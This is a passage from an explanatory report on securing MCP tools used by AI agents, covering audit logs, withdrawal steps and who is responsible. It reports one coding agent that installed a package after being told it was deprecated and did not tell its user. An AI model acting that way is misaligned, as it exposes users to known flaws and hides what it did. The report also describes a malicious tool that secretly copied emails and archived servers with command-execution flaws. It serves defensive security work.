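Approved tools also need to be rechecked regularly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days and found that concentrating on the tools that have changed most often leaves too many changes unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to exact contents and periodically checking every server.

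### The logs needed for an investigation

If the converter turns out to be malicious, the company has to find out what data the converter received and which payments it affected. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also recommends keeping an inventory of all agents and tools, with their versions and known problems. MCP leaves the details of audit logs to implementers, many of whom record very little.

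A hash can show whether a stored result has changed, but nobody can calculate the original amount from it, so the company should keep the converter's actual amounts. It should also record a hash of the definition and of the complete package list, because the version number alone did not identify the code in Corelight's test.

The postmark-mcp theft would not have appeared in the agent's log, because the tool's code added the extra recipient after the agent called it. Koi therefore told users to search their email logs for the hidden address. The equivalent for the converter is a record of its network connections, kept by a program that the converter's developer doesn't control.

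Someone should check these records if a tool's hash changes, or if the tool gains new dependencies, calls unknown domains or suddenly behaves differently. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* (2025) lists all four changes. Each can also come from a legitimate update, so the company might suspend the tool while an employee investigates.

### Withdrawing a tool

The advice that followed the postmark-mcp theft can be adapted to the converter:

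1. **Stop it.** The company blocks the converter at the gateway, removes it from every agent's settings and ends any copies still running. Snyk also advises blocking the address that receives the stolen data.
2. **Keep the evidence.** Before uninstalling the converter, an employee saves the logs and a copy of the package, since the developer may delete the public one.
3. **Replace credentials.** These include any that the tool held and any that passed through it, such as passwords in forwarded emails. The company should do this only after stopping the tool, which might otherwise receive the new ones. The NSA noted in May that MCP did not specify how to revoke tokens, so the company has to cancel them with the service that issued them.
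4. **Find the affected work.** The search covers every task since the bad version first ran, including later payments that used a rate saved in the agent's notes.
5. **Tell others.** The company informs the people whose data leaked, the suppliers it underpaid and the registry that lists the converter. Koi also advises reporting confirmed breaches to the authorities.

A public warning makes the first step faster. If the inventory records exact versions, a program can check it daily against databases such as OSV and disable any tool listed there.

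### Who has to act

Marking a tool as withdrawn does not ensure that anyone stops using it. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research by Glow Labs on example servers from Anthropic that their maintainers archived in May 2025. People and programs have since downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times. In 98% of the coding sessions that Glow Labs examined, the agent apparently chose the old package from its training data. The researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested such a server, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often agents do this across all coding sessions.

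They found four serious flaws in these servers, one of which lets an attacker run any command on the user's computer. The maintainers said they would not fix the flaws because the project was archived. They offered to consider marking the npm package as deprecated, but npm still installs deprecated packages. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a message that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Glow Labs has not seen anyone exploit the flaws.

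Several parties could reduce the risk, but their duties are often unclear:

| Who | What they can do | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fix flaws, announce changes and withdraw bad versions | How long they must support a tool after abandoning it |
| Registry | Remove a tool, record its definitions and publish changes | Whether it must warn people who have already installed the tool |
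| Maker of the host | Ask again after a change and refuse withdrawn tools | Whether it must disable copies that are already installed |
| Operator | Stop the tool, replace credentials and inform those affected | How it will learn of a problem that nobody else announces |

*Same Name, Different Server* recommends that registries store tool definitions and require new consent when a server moves to another address. Hosting platforms could help too. All 56 reachable servers that Sohail took from the Smithery directory ran behind Smithery's own gateway, so Smithery could probably cut off a malicious server for all its customers at once.

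Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow Labs wants coding agents to refuse deprecated servers or at least warn users, but points out that every product would have to do so. Companies could also retrain their models to forget the old names, but he considers this too expensive to be likely. He thinks only a fix from the package's owners would protect people who keep using the package.

The invoice company can't wait for these parties to agree. It should put one employee in charge of the converter, with a deputy for holidays, and let either switch it off without further approval. Until the company has checked a replacement, employees can convert the amounts at the official rate.
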